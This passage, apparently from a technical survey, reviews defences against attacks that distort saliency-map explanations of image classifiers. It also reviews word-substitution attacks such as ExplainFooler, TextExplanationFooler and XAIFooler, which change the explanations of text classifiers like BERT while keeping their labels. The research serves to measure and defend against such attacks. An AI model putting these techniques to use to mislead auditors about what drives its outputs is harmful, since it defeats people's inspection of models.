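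In standard adversarial training, due to Madry and colleagues, the network learns from the altered picture with the largest error. By completeness, the entries of IG(x, x′) sum to the change in error, so adversarial training is the new objective with λ = 1 and a plain sum in place of ‖·‖₁. If one pixel raises the error by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the sum is 0 and adversarial training adds no penalty, but the new penalty is 6. In a one-layer network the two objectives are the same, because the worst attack changes every pixel in the direction that raises the error, so nothing cancels.

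Training alternates between searching for the x′ with the largest penalty and adjusting the weights to reduce that penalty. A second variant, IG-SUM-NORM, also replaces loss(x) with loss(x′), which combines the penalty with adversarial training. Chen, Wu and colleagues then used Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on the integrated-gradients maps. The table gives the average top-k intersection after the attack, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets. Here k is 1,000 for flowers and 100 for the other datasets.

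| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM (first variant) | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% (99.2%) | 63% (98.4%) | 71% (98.7%) | 72% (98.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% (90.9%) | 46% (85.7%) | 59% (85.1%) | 72% (85.4%) |
| Traffic signs | 54% (98.6%) | 69% (97.6%) | 75% (97.0%) | 74% (95.7%) |
| Flowers | 8% (86.8%) | 56% (83.8%) | 65% (85.3%) | 66% (82.4%) |

The new penalty's benefit varies by dataset. Adversarial training alone accounts for 48 of the 58 points that IG-SUM-NORM gains over ordinary training on flowers, but only 7 of 33 on Fashion-MNIST. The advantage is less consistent by rank correlation, where IG-NORM is slightly behind adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and flowers. IG-SUM-NORM is ahead of adversarial training on all four datasets by both measures.

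The attacker in these tests used the retrained network's gradients, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. However, the training only partly worked. On MNIST, the ordinary error had fallen to about 1 by the end of training, but the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Differentiating integrated gradients requires second derivatives, which may be numerically unstable. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that training became very erratic as networks got deeper.

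Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tried a more direct penalty, the squared distance between the gradient maps of a picture and of a version altered by an explanation attack. With this penalty, more than 80% of the top quarter of pixels on MNIST stayed in the top quarter after a new attack, compared with 57% for an ordinary network, and accuracy fell only slightly. They used a small network with softplus units, which avoid the problem with second derivatives of ReLUs. It is therefore unclear how well the penalty would work on a large ReLU network.

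A penalty on curvature does not require running attacks during training. The Hessian H for an ImageNet picture has about 23 billion entries, but a program can estimate the sum of their squares without computing H. It computes the product H·v for a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average squared length of H·v equals that sum. Keeping the sum small limits how fast the gradient can change in any direction at a training picture, but does not directly limit curvature a short distance away, where an attacker may look. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues had much steadier maps under random noise, with no loss of accuracy, but this was not shown under an explanation attack.

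### What adversarial training does to a map

Many people already train networks to resist adversarial examples, so it would be convenient if this also made the networks' explanations more stable. Gradient maps from these networks look better than the grainy maps from ordinary networks, and often show the outline of the object.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) explains this connection with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x, where x is the picture and w is the saliency map. The smallest change to x that flips its label has length |w·x| / ‖w‖. This equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and w, ignoring sign. For x = (3, 4), flipping the label takes a change of length 3 if w = (1, 0), but length 5 if w = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x. The most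 robust linear classifier for a picture is therefore the one whose map looks most like the picture.

To test whether this holds for deep networks, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and a series of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, varying robustness by penalizing the size of the gradient rather than by adversarial training. The typical alignment between picture and map rose with typical robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. The link was weaker than in the linear theory, but it was stronger in networks that were closer to linear. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) also found some effect in the other direction, as networks trained to match clear maps became harder to fool.

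Etmann and colleagues warned against equating alignment with interpretability. A black background pixel in a digit image has the value 0, so it contributes nothing to w·x even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. Alignment also compares a picture only with its own map, so it does not directly measure fragility, which is how much the maps of two neighbouring pictures differ.

Maps from adversarially trained networks are also sparse, with most of the score on few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gave a mathematical reason. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε can raise a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training against this attacker therefore favours gradients with a small sum. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their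 sums are 1 and about 1.4, so training favours the first, which is sparser.

Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks. As the amount of data and the number of units grow, while ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable error. Among such classifiers, this one minimises the average of that sum plus a measure of complexity. The theorem's objective equals adversarial training exactly for one choice of training error and only resembles it for others, though the two gave very similar results on CIFAR-10. The gradients are sparse because the attacker's change is limited at each pixel. If the total length of the change were limited instead, training would penalise the gradient's ordinary length, which does not favour sparse gradients.

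A sparse map can still be unstable. The maps of the larger-input network are as sparse as possible, with all the importance on one input, but at the corner that importance switches to a different input.

Experiments on stability have had mixed results. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training makes gradient maps more stable under random noise but less stable relative to changes in the class scores (relative output stability). In their experiments, it also reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

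As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues blurred the network's internal activity after its first block of layers and added the result back to the unblurred version. This improved relative output stability in all six combinations of dataset and explanation method, but never back to the level of an ordinary network. In a user study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Neither result shows how the maps would fare under an explanation attack, because the researchers used random noise to measure stability to input changes.

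Levine and colleagues ran such an attack. On MNIST, 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there in an adversarially trained network, compared with 57.3% in an ordinary one, so the training had almost no effect. Chen, Wu and colleagues had found a gain of 16 points on the same dataset. They tested integrated gradients and counted the top 100 pixels, while Levine and colleagues tested plain gradients and counted the top 196. The attacks and training procedures also differed, and Levine and colleagues allowed a large change, equivalent to moving all 784 pixels by about a third of a standard deviation. Adversarial training may help when the changes are small and the maps use integrated gradients, without helping in general.

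Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add two penalties to adversarial training. One penalizes differences between the Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered images, and the other penalizes maps that stray from a region marked as meaningful. They include the second because a network can have a perfectly stable map and still rely on the background. The full method adds about 16% to training time. However, it generates the altered images with an attack on the label, so the network isn't trained on the images that would disturb its maps most.

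### Guaranteeing part of the top k

A network that withstands one attack may fail against a stronger one, so Levine and colleagues computed a certificate, the minimum number of top-k pixels guaranteed to stay in the top k under any attack within a given limit.

Their method is a form of randomised smoothing, which researchers had first used to certify labels. It takes any explanation with scores between 0 and 1 and averages it over copies of the picture with added normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A small change to the picture changes the average only slightly, because the noisy copies of two neighbouring pictures largely overlap. Levine and colleagues proved that a change of length ρ to the picture moves Φ⁻¹(h) by at most ρ/σ, where h is an average score and Φ⁻¹(h) is the point below which a share h of the standard normal distribution lies.

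One pixel can therefore gain at most 2ρ/σ on another on the converted scale. If ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, this limit is 0.3. An average score of 0.80 converts to 0.84. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.54, which converts back to about 0.71. After any change of length 0.03, a pixel with that average score will still outrank every pixel whose average score was below 0.70.

To certify that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels stay there, it is enough to check that the 60th pixel is safe from the 140th in this sense. If fewer than 60 stayed, at least 41 new pixels would have entered the top 100. Only 40 pixels hold ranks 101 to 140, so at least one new pixel would have come from below rank 140. But the first 60 pixels are all certain to outrank that pixel, so they would also be in the top 100, which contradicts the assumption. In general, at least i of the top k pixels stay if the pixel at rank i is safe from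 the one at rank 2k − i.

A computer can only estimate the averages. With the 50 noisy copies usual for SmoothGrad, each estimate for an ImageNet picture can be off by up to 0.395 in either direction. The method could then guarantee the order of two pixels only if their average scores were at least 0.79 apart, a gap too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which cuts the possible error to 0.031 but takes more than 100 times as much computation per map. The guarantee then holds with 95% probability.

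Ordinary SmoothGrad got practically no guarantee of stability, but a modified version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, got useful ones. In each noisy copy of the image, the top pixels (the top 10%, for example) score 1 and all others score 0, so a pixel's average is how often it makes the top group. This spreads the averages further apart, but it discards how much more important one top pixel is than another.

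For ImageNet, the guarantees cover changes of length up to 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In an 8-bit image, that is enough to change 58 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each. An attack that changed every value by 8 levels, the most that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, would have a length of about 12, or 400 times as much. The guarantees are mathematically valid, but the changes they cover are too small to include the attacks that prompted them.

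Levine and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps on CIFAR-10. Sparsified SmoothGrad has no usable gradient, so they attacked a slightly relaxed version. It resisted the attack much better than SmoothGrad, and about as well as a variant that averages squared gradients. That variant has almost no certificate, so a weak certificate doesn't show that a map is fragile. But the attacker used only 512 noisy copies when the defence used 8,192, so an attack with more copies might have changed the maps more.

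### Certifying single pixels

Later certificates tightened the bound or covered other measures of similarity between whole maps. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) objected that users cannot tell from one number per picture which parts of the map to trust, and certified each pixel separately.

Their procedure labels a pixel "important" if it is in the top K% of the map and "unimportant" otherwise, and repeats this for 100 noisy copies of the picture. If the copies give 99.9% confidence that one label has a probability above 75%, the pixel gets that label and a guarantee. Otherwise, the method abstains. The guarantee's size follows from the same limit as before. A probability of 75% corresponds to 0.674 on the converted scale, so a change must be longer than 0.674·σ to bring it below 50%. With σ = 0.15, the radius is 0.10.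 If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this covers one-level changes to about 650 values of an 8-bit picture, still less than half a percent of them.

Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers. For pixel-level maps, they could certify almost nothing for the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation did far better, and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and averages the effects on the output, did best. All methods did better at the network's last layer, where the maps are coarser.

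A saliency map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. At the last layer of a ResNet-18, the gradient produced nearly the same grid pattern for every picture, yet most of its pixels were certified. To catch such cases, Anani and colleagues joined four pictures of different classes into one and checked whether the certified pixels for a class lay in the right quarter. The last-layer gradient did no better than chance. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best balance between performance on this test, the share of pixels certified, and the drop in the network's confidence when the certified pixels were removed.

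The certificate for layer-wise relevance propagation applies only to the smoothed map with two labels, and only for very small changes. It is therefore compatible with the targeted attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues, which made the method's ordinary maps show a cat. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed certified limits on how far a map can change, and methods that enforce such a limit by design, among the open problems.

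### Guarantees of a different kind

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, smooth a model so that its output changes only gradually as one hides or reveals parts of the input. Their guarantee covers this kind of masking, but it does not ensure that the explanation map stays stable under small changes in pixel values. The method works with any classifier and with explanations such as LIME and SHAP, and they tested it on image and language models.

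*FAME* (2026) belongs to a line of work on abductive explanations. Such an explanation is a set of input parts that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction under any change to the other parts within the budget. It is minimal if removing any part breaks the guarantee. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also derives its explanation from a proof about the prediction. It contrasts this approach with work by Wicker and colleagues, who certify that gradient maps stay stable under changes to the input or the model's weights.

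A sufficient set can be correct and still change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, "high income" and "large savings" are each minimal explanations. A program that returns whichever it finds first could give two nearly identical applicants different explanations, both provably correct.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a system's explanations can fail under conditions where its predictions are still reliable, so a guarantee about the prediction does not cover the explanation. It also argues that hardly any tools exist for certifying explanations. It proposes certifying operating conditions statistically, by requiring a minimum level of faithfulness and a maximum level of instability. This would describe how explanations behave under conditions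 like those tested, which is useful against faulty sensors but weaker than a guarantee covering every possible change to a single image.

### Repairs that assume continuous inputs

Most of these repairs rely on inputs that can change by a tiny amount. SmoothGrad and the certificates of Levine and Anani add normally distributed noise to every input value, but a word such as "good" can't be changed slightly in this way. A program can add noise to the numbers that represent the word, but the guarantee then covers only changes much smaller than those usually caused by replacing one word with another.

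β-smoothing and curvature penalties don't alter the input, so they can run on a text model, but the curvature limits behind them are of little use for a change as large as a new word. The penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues integrates along a line between two inputs, and most points between two words represent no word at all.

Adversarial training is more flexible because it needs only examples of damaging changes. For text models, researchers have used word substitutions. Masking also works for text, because words are as easy to hide as patches of pixels. Graphs, whose connections are either present or absent, have needed separate guarantees.

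## From pixels to words: attacks on text classifiers, 2021 to 2023

Ghorbani and colleagues suspected in 2017 that fragile explanations extended beyond images, but nearly four years passed before anyone published an explanation attack on text classifiers. A text classifier assigns a document to a category, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Three of the four conditions for a fragile explanation also apply to text unchanged: the label stays the same, the explanation changes substantially and the model stays fixed. The fourth, that the change to the input is small, has to be redefined for text.

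### What counts as a small change to a text

A text classifier first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A gradient method scores each of these numbers, and a program adds up the results to get one score per token. If S is the class score and X_{j,i} is the j-th number in the embedding of token i, the two usual formulas are

gradient: score_i = Σ_j |∂S/∂X_{j,i}|

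integrated gradients: score_i = Σ_j (contribution of X_{j,i} to the change in S since the baseline)

The gradient formula drops the signs before adding, while integrated gradients keeps them. If a token's embedding had two numbers, with contributions of 0.5 and −0.4, integrated gradients would score the token at 0.1, even though both numbers affect the prediction. A negative total means the token counts against the predicted class.

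An attacker can calculate which direction to move an embedding to damage the saliency map most, but there is usually no word at the resulting point. The attacker has to choose from existing words, and the per-pixel limit ε no longer applies. Counting changed letters is no substitute for that limit. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) points out that words with similar letters can have entirely different meanings. For example, "bad" and "bat" differ by one letter.

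The attacks on text instead combine several limits:

- They replace only a certain share of the words.
- Each replacement has to be a near-synonym. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" ends up near "bad". Most of the attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings by Mrkšić and colleagues, which pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.
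- The replacement has to be the same part of speech as the original word.
- Stop words, such as "the" and "of", stay as they are.
- Some attacks also run both texts through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and require the two lists to be similar.

These are automatic substitutes for "means the same", and human readers may disagree with them.

The search also changes, because no gradient leads from one altered text to the next. Suppose an attacker wants to replace four words in a 45-word news item and has 15 synonyms for each word. There are about 7.5 billion ways to do this. The attacks therefore replace one word at a time and keep the replacement that changes the explanation most, which takes only about 100 explanations. The method comes from TextFooler, a 2020 attack by Jin and colleagues that aims to change the label a classifier gives a text.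 *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on LIME followed a similar procedure, and tries other search methods. A search of this kind can miss a combination of replacements that would greatly change the explanation, so a failed attack doesn't show that the explanation is stable.

### ExplainFooler

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, adapted the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to text. Their algorithm, ExplainFooler, has five steps:

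1. Remove each word from the text in turn and record how much the prediction changes. Rank the words by this effect, which gives the leave-one-out ranking.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted embeddings.
3. Put each neighbour in its place. Discard every text that breaks one of the limits or gets a different label.
4. Compute a saliency map for each remaining text and measure how much it differs from the original map.
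5. Continue with the next word in the ranking until half of the words are new. For each number of replacements, return the text with the most different map.

Transformers split rare words into several tokens, so a synonym may have more tokens than the word it replaces, and the saliency maps for the original and altered texts would then have different lengths. Sinha and colleagues gave each word the token score with the largest absolute value. Averaging would have let positive and negative scores cancel out.

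They used two measures of difference in step 4. One is the ordinary L2 distance between the two lists of scores. The other is the change in the location of mass, a one-dimensional version of the centre of mass:

LOM = Σ t · score_t / Σ score_t

Here t is the token's position, counting from 0. The formula can put the location outside the text when some scores are negative, as they can be with integrated gradients. For example, in a text of three tokens, scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5 sum to only 0.1, which puts the location at −9. A small change in the scores can therefore change the location a lot.

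One of their examples starts from a film review that the model correctly classifies as negative:

| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Change in location of mass |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The first swap causes most of the change in the map and hardly lowers the model's confidence. The next two change the map only a little more, but they lower the confidence to 0.57, which is barely enough to predict "negative". The last row is therefore weak evidence of a fragile explanation.

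The first swap has a different weakness: it replaces "tedious", the word that expresses the sentiment. Such swaps are likely because step 1 starts the search with the words that affect the prediction most. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, objected that replacing the most predictive words naturally changes the explanation. If "exasperating" is a stronger sign of a bad review than "tedious", a correct map should give it a larger share of the importance.

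Sinha and colleagues ran their main experiments on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two variants of the transformer BERT, and on an adversarially trained BERT. They took texts from SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), AG News (news items in four categories) and IMDB (full-length film reviews). They reported that rank correlation dropped by over 20% when the attack changed less than 10% of the words. The table shows the average rank correlation between the integrated-gradients maps before and after such a change. For the last column, the algorithm picked permitted replacements at random instead of searching for those that changed the map most.

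| Dataset and model | Search by L2 distance | Search by location of mass | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AG News, DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In every row, choosing synonyms at random causes more than half the drop in correlation that the search by L2 distance causes. On IMDB with DistilBERT, the search lowers the correlation by only 0.02 more than random choice does. In the image experiments, by contrast, attacks did far more damage than random noise of the same size. The text results mostly show that these maps are sensitive to changes in wording, and only secondarily that an attacker can exploit this.

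Replacing more words lowers the correlation further. When the search by L2 distance replaced 40% to 50% of the words in SST-2 sentences, the correlation on DistilBERT was 0.31, compared with 0.47 for random choices. These averages slightly understate the drop, because Sinha and colleagues counted every negative correlation as zero.

The top-50% intersection, the share of words in the more important half that stay there, changed less. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, with under 10% of words swapped, it was 77% after the attack and 81% after random swaps. Shuffling the words' scores would give about 50%, so most of the important words stayed in the top half.

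The fall in confidence does not explain all of the results. DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps, but RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98. RoBERTa's maps still changed about as much as DistilBERT's when the attack replaced under 10% of the words. RoBERTa's results therefore come closer to meeting the stricter definition of a fragile explanation, which requires the model's outputs to stay nearly constant.

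### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, worked in parallel with Sinha and colleagues and tested more models. They defined the robustness of an explanation A for a text s as

r = 1 − max d(A(s̃), A(s)), with d = 1 − (Pearson correlation + 1) / 2

The maximum runs over altered texts s̃ that keep the original's predicted label and stay within the limits on wording. The distance d is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, ½ for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. So if the worst altered text has a map unrelated to the original map, r is ½.

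The definition does not account for how much the text changed, so an attack that replaces two words counts the same as one that replaces twenty if both affect the map equally. A later thesis in the same line of work, *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, argues that a measure of robustness should include the size of the change, as the local Lipschitz constant does for images.

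TextExplanationFooler is a black-box attack, so it needs no gradients even if the explanation method uses them. Like ExplainFooler, it ranks the words and then replaces them one by one, but it ranks each word by how much the explanation, rather than the prediction, changes when the word's embedding is set to zero. Starting at the top of the ranking, it tries up to 15 synonyms for each word and keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original without changing the predicted label. It never inserts or deletes words, because the two explanations would then have different lengths.

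In one example, a model classifies a review of a horror film as positive with 99% confidence. The attack replaces two of the review's 18 words, "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The confidence remains at 99%, but the Pearson correlation between the integrated-gradients maps before and after the attack is only 0.18. Neither of the original words is one that would decide the classification by itself, unlike "tedious" in the ExplainFooler example.

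The experiments covered five datasets, and the published version from Ivankay and colleagues gives these details:

| Dataset | Average words | Categories | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 22 | 2 | 73.0% to 87.7% |
| AG's News | 45 | 4 | 89.7% to 94.2% |
| Yelp (reviews by star rating) | 159 | 5 | 49.0% to 67.6% |
| IMDB | 270 | 2 | 82.0% to 93.7% |
| Fake News | 919 | 2 | 98.9% to 100% |

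Ivankay and colleagues trained six kinds of network. The three older designs were a convolutional network, an LSTM (which processes words in order and keeps a running memory) and an LSTM with an attention layer. The other three were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, though they did not use XLNet for Yelp. They attacked gradient maps and integrated gradients on every network, and attention weights on the four that have them.

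They varied the limit on replaced words up to 40% and plotted the average correlation between the maps against the share of words the attack actually replaced. They plotted the same curve for a random attack, which kept the part-of-speech and stop-word rules but picked both the words and the synonyms at random. TextExplanationFooler disturbed the maps significantly more than the random attack on all datasets, models and explanation methods. This held for the Yelp models, some of which were wrong half the time, and for the Fake News models, which were almost never wrong, so fragile explanations are not limited to poor classifiers.

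No architecture was clearly more robust than the others when the explanation was a gradient map or integrated gradients. But the attention weights of transformers seemed more stable than the explanations from the older networks.

Averaging may partly explain this stability. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that compute separate sets of attention weights. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of the 144 heads separately, because changes in different heads would otherwise average out. When the attack could replace up to 20% of the words, they found that heads within a layer were about equally stable, but that the weights in later layers changed more than those in earlier ones.

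They left the explanation to future work. One plausible explanation is that the first layer computes its attention weights directly from the tokens and their positions, so replacing one word has little effect on how the other words attend to each other. Later layers compute theirs from values that already combine information from the whole text, so replacing one word can change the weights everywhere. In that case, how stable an attention map looks depends on which layer a person chooses to display.

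### Attacks without access to the model

The attacker may not know which model or explanation method is in use. To test this, Ivankay and colleagues altered texts to attack one combination of model and method, then reused them on another. For example, they took texts that disturb BERT's attention weights and checked whether they also disturb a convolutional network's integrated-gradients maps.

The reused texts worked better than random replacements. With about 10% of the words replaced, some lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more. They still fell well short of an attack designed for the combination being tested. But the damage carried over from BERT to a convolutional network with different embeddings, so it cannot depend only on quirks of a single network.

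They also prepared lists of replacements in advance. They attacked half of each test set with all their models and explanation methods, and recorded the most common replacement for each word. The IMDB list begins with "cinematographic" for "movie", "cine" for "film" and "decent" for "good". The AG's News list includes "avowed" for "said" and "tar" for "oil". To alter a new text, the attacker goes down the list and replaces every listed word found in the text, until the text reaches the limit.

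The lists still reduced the correlation between the maps when applied to the other half of the test set. Preparing the lists takes many queries, but using them takes none, so anyone with a copy could alter a text before submitting it. Some replacements may change the label, which the attacker wants to avoid. TextExplanationFooler checks the label after every swap, but someone using a list without access to the model cannot. Texts designed for a different model have the same problem.

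### Replacing a single word

A limit of 10% still allows about 27 replacements in an average IMDB review. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, replacing only one, two or three words. They chose replacements with a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic components. "Writer", for instance, has the components "human", "compile" and "literature", so words that share all three, such as "poet" and "author", can replace it. The search ranks words by their effect on the prediction and rejects any replacement that changes the label.

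The experiment used 500 correctly classified texts from each dataset, each 10 to 100 words long. The table shows the average rank correlation for BERT after the attack replaced one word. In the middle column, the search went through the words in random order instead of starting with the most important ones.

| Explanation method | SST-2 | SST-2, random word order | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
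| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Changing even one word can therefore alter a map considerably, at least for gradient × input on short texts. Yang and colleagues concluded that methods that alter the input and observe the output are more stable than gradient methods. The table only partly supports this, since it shows that integrated gradients, a gradient method, is more stable than leave-one-out, which removes words.

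The gaps between the methods also depend on the model, and part of the instability comes from the network, as it does with images. On SST-2 with a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, all five correlations were between 0.75 and 0.81. Gradient × input, the least stable method on BERT at 0.48, reached 0.75 on the BiLSTM.

LIME ranked first here, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found it the least stable of seven methods on handwritten digits. They blamed LIME's division of a picture into patches, a problem that does not arise for text, which is already divided into words. Their measure also magnified any random variation, unlike the rank correlation that Yang and colleagues used.

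Their results also show how much the choice of measure matters. After one swap on SST-2, 80% of the positions in LIME's ranking had changed, but most words had moved only a little. The rank correlation was 0.80, and on average 3.87 of the five most important words were still among the top five.

How much the choice of words matters seems to depend on how many the attacker may replace. Yang and colleagues found that going through the words in random order made the attack clearly weaker. In the experiments of Ivankay and colleagues, a random order weakened TextExplanationFooler only a little, while a random choice of synonym made it almost as weak as the fully random attack. They also found that the order mattered less as the share of replaced words grew. An attacker who can replace 40% of the words will reach most of the useful ones in any order, so picking the right word matters more when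 only one can be replaced.

### Separating the attack on LIME from LIME's own noise

LIME removes words at random, so it can give two different explanations of the same text. If the explanation changes after a text is altered, the alteration may not be the cause. Burger and colleagues measured this random variation before they attacked LIME.

The software that Burger and colleagues used makes 5,000 altered copies of a text by default for each explanation. They kept the texts and models the same, varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with the default one. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for a dataset on gender bias and 71.5% for IMDB reviews.

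Long texts need more copies because LIME has to estimate more word scores. The IMDB reviews in this experiment average 230 tokens, so ExplainFooler's 500 copies would provide only about two per token. Burger and colleagues argued that this setting greatly overestimates LIME's instability. The criticism applies less to the rank correlations that Sinha and colleagues published for LIME, which cover only the shorter texts of SST-2 and AG News. Burger and colleagues found that explanations of short texts were quite stable with far fewer copies than the default.

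The paper's own attack, XAIFooler, uses 4,500 copies for IMDB, 2,500 for the symptom descriptions and 1,500 for the gender-bias texts, which average only 11 tokens. It also addresses the objection about predictive words by never replacing any of the k most important words in the original explanation, where k is 5, 3 or 2 depending on the dataset. The search goes through the remaining words in order of their effect on the prediction and keeps replacements that make the explanation less similar to the original. The paper's main text limits replacements to 10% of the words, with at least three always allowed, but its appendix gives the limit as 20%.

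Comparing two LIME explanations requires a suitable measure, because a replaced word disappears from the list and a new one takes its place. Spearman's rank correlation needs both lists to contain the same words. It also treats a swap of the top two words like a swap of the bottom two. Burger and colleagues used rank-biased overlap instead:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(k−1) · (share of words that the two top-k lists have in common)

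The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and p lies between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the top of the list counts most. If the original order is A, B, C, swapping the first two words gives an overlap of 0.50, while swapping the last two gives 0.88. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

In one example, a model predicts a diagnosis from a patient's description of a skin rash, dry skin and joint pain. XAIFooler replaces "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stays the same, but "joint" falls from third to eleventh place in the explanation, although the sentence about joint pain is unchanged.

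For the main experiments, Burger and colleagues compared XAIFooler with random replacements and with LIME's noise on the unaltered text. The table gives the average share of the top k words that stayed in the top k for DistilBERT:

| Dataset | Same text, LIME's noise only | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, k = 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Symptoms, k = 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Gender bias, k = 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

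On IMDB, random replacements had no visible effect beyond the noise. XAIFooler had a modest effect, leaving about 3.8 of the top five words in place, compared with about 4.2 under noise alone. On the very short gender-bias texts, random replacements did nearly as much damage as XAIFooler, possibly because three new words make up more than a quarter of an average text.

The order of the top words changed more than which words were at the top. Averaged over all datasets and models, the attack moved the top words 128% further through the ranking than LIME's noise did, and 22% further than the same search guided by L2 distance, which supports the choice of rank-biased overlap. These changes can't come from replacing the most important words, because the attack left those in the text.

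Some of the effect may come from how LIME defines a word. In a social media post that a classifier had flagged as hate speech, XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", a word the post already contained elsewhere, and "thinking" rose from fifth to first place. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so after the change it treated the two words as one, which had more influence on the output.

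The noise that Burger and colleagues set out to exclude could also inflate the search's results. The search tries many replacements, runs LIME on each and keeps the explanation that differs most from the original. Some explanations will differ more by chance, and the search tends to select them, whereas a single new run on the original text involves no such selection. Running LIME again on the finished text, with new random copies, would remove this advantage. The concern is greater for ExplainFooler's LIME results, because 500 copies leave more noise. Gradient maps and integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so their results do not have this problem.

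## How far the text result holds, 2022 to 2026

Replacing a few words can change a text classifier's saliency map while the predicted label stays the same, but four objections could weaken that finding. Readers might notice the new words, or the new text might mean something else. Ordinary variation in wording might have little effect on the map. The instability might come from the classifier rather than the explanation method. And the similarity measures might exaggerate how much the explanation changed.

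### Changes that a reader would notice

The first example that Ivankay and colleagues gave for TextExplanationFooler is a news item about Romania offering the US military a base. The attack replaces "location" with "places", "romania" with "rumania" and "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The model's confidence in the category "World" only falls from 99% to 97%, while the correlation between the saliency maps before and after the attack drops to −0.07. But replacing Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, with a different politician changes what the item reports, so a faithful map might well change too. The attack's list of common replacements for news texts has the same problem. Its first entry replaces "reuters", a news agency, with "goldman".

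The altered texts also tend to read badly. Sinha and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. After the attack on DistilBERT guided by L2 distance, average perplexity rose from 131 to 287 for film-review sentences and from 76 to 241 for news items.

Later in 2022, Ivankay and colleagues built the size of the text change into their measure of robustness:

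k = max (distance between the two maps) / (distance between the two texts)

The numerator of the fraction is the distance d from their earlier definition. For the denominator, they used either the distance between the two texts' sentence embeddings or the relative rise in perplexity. They counted new grammatical errors separately. A high k means a barely perceptible change to the text changed the saliency map a lot.

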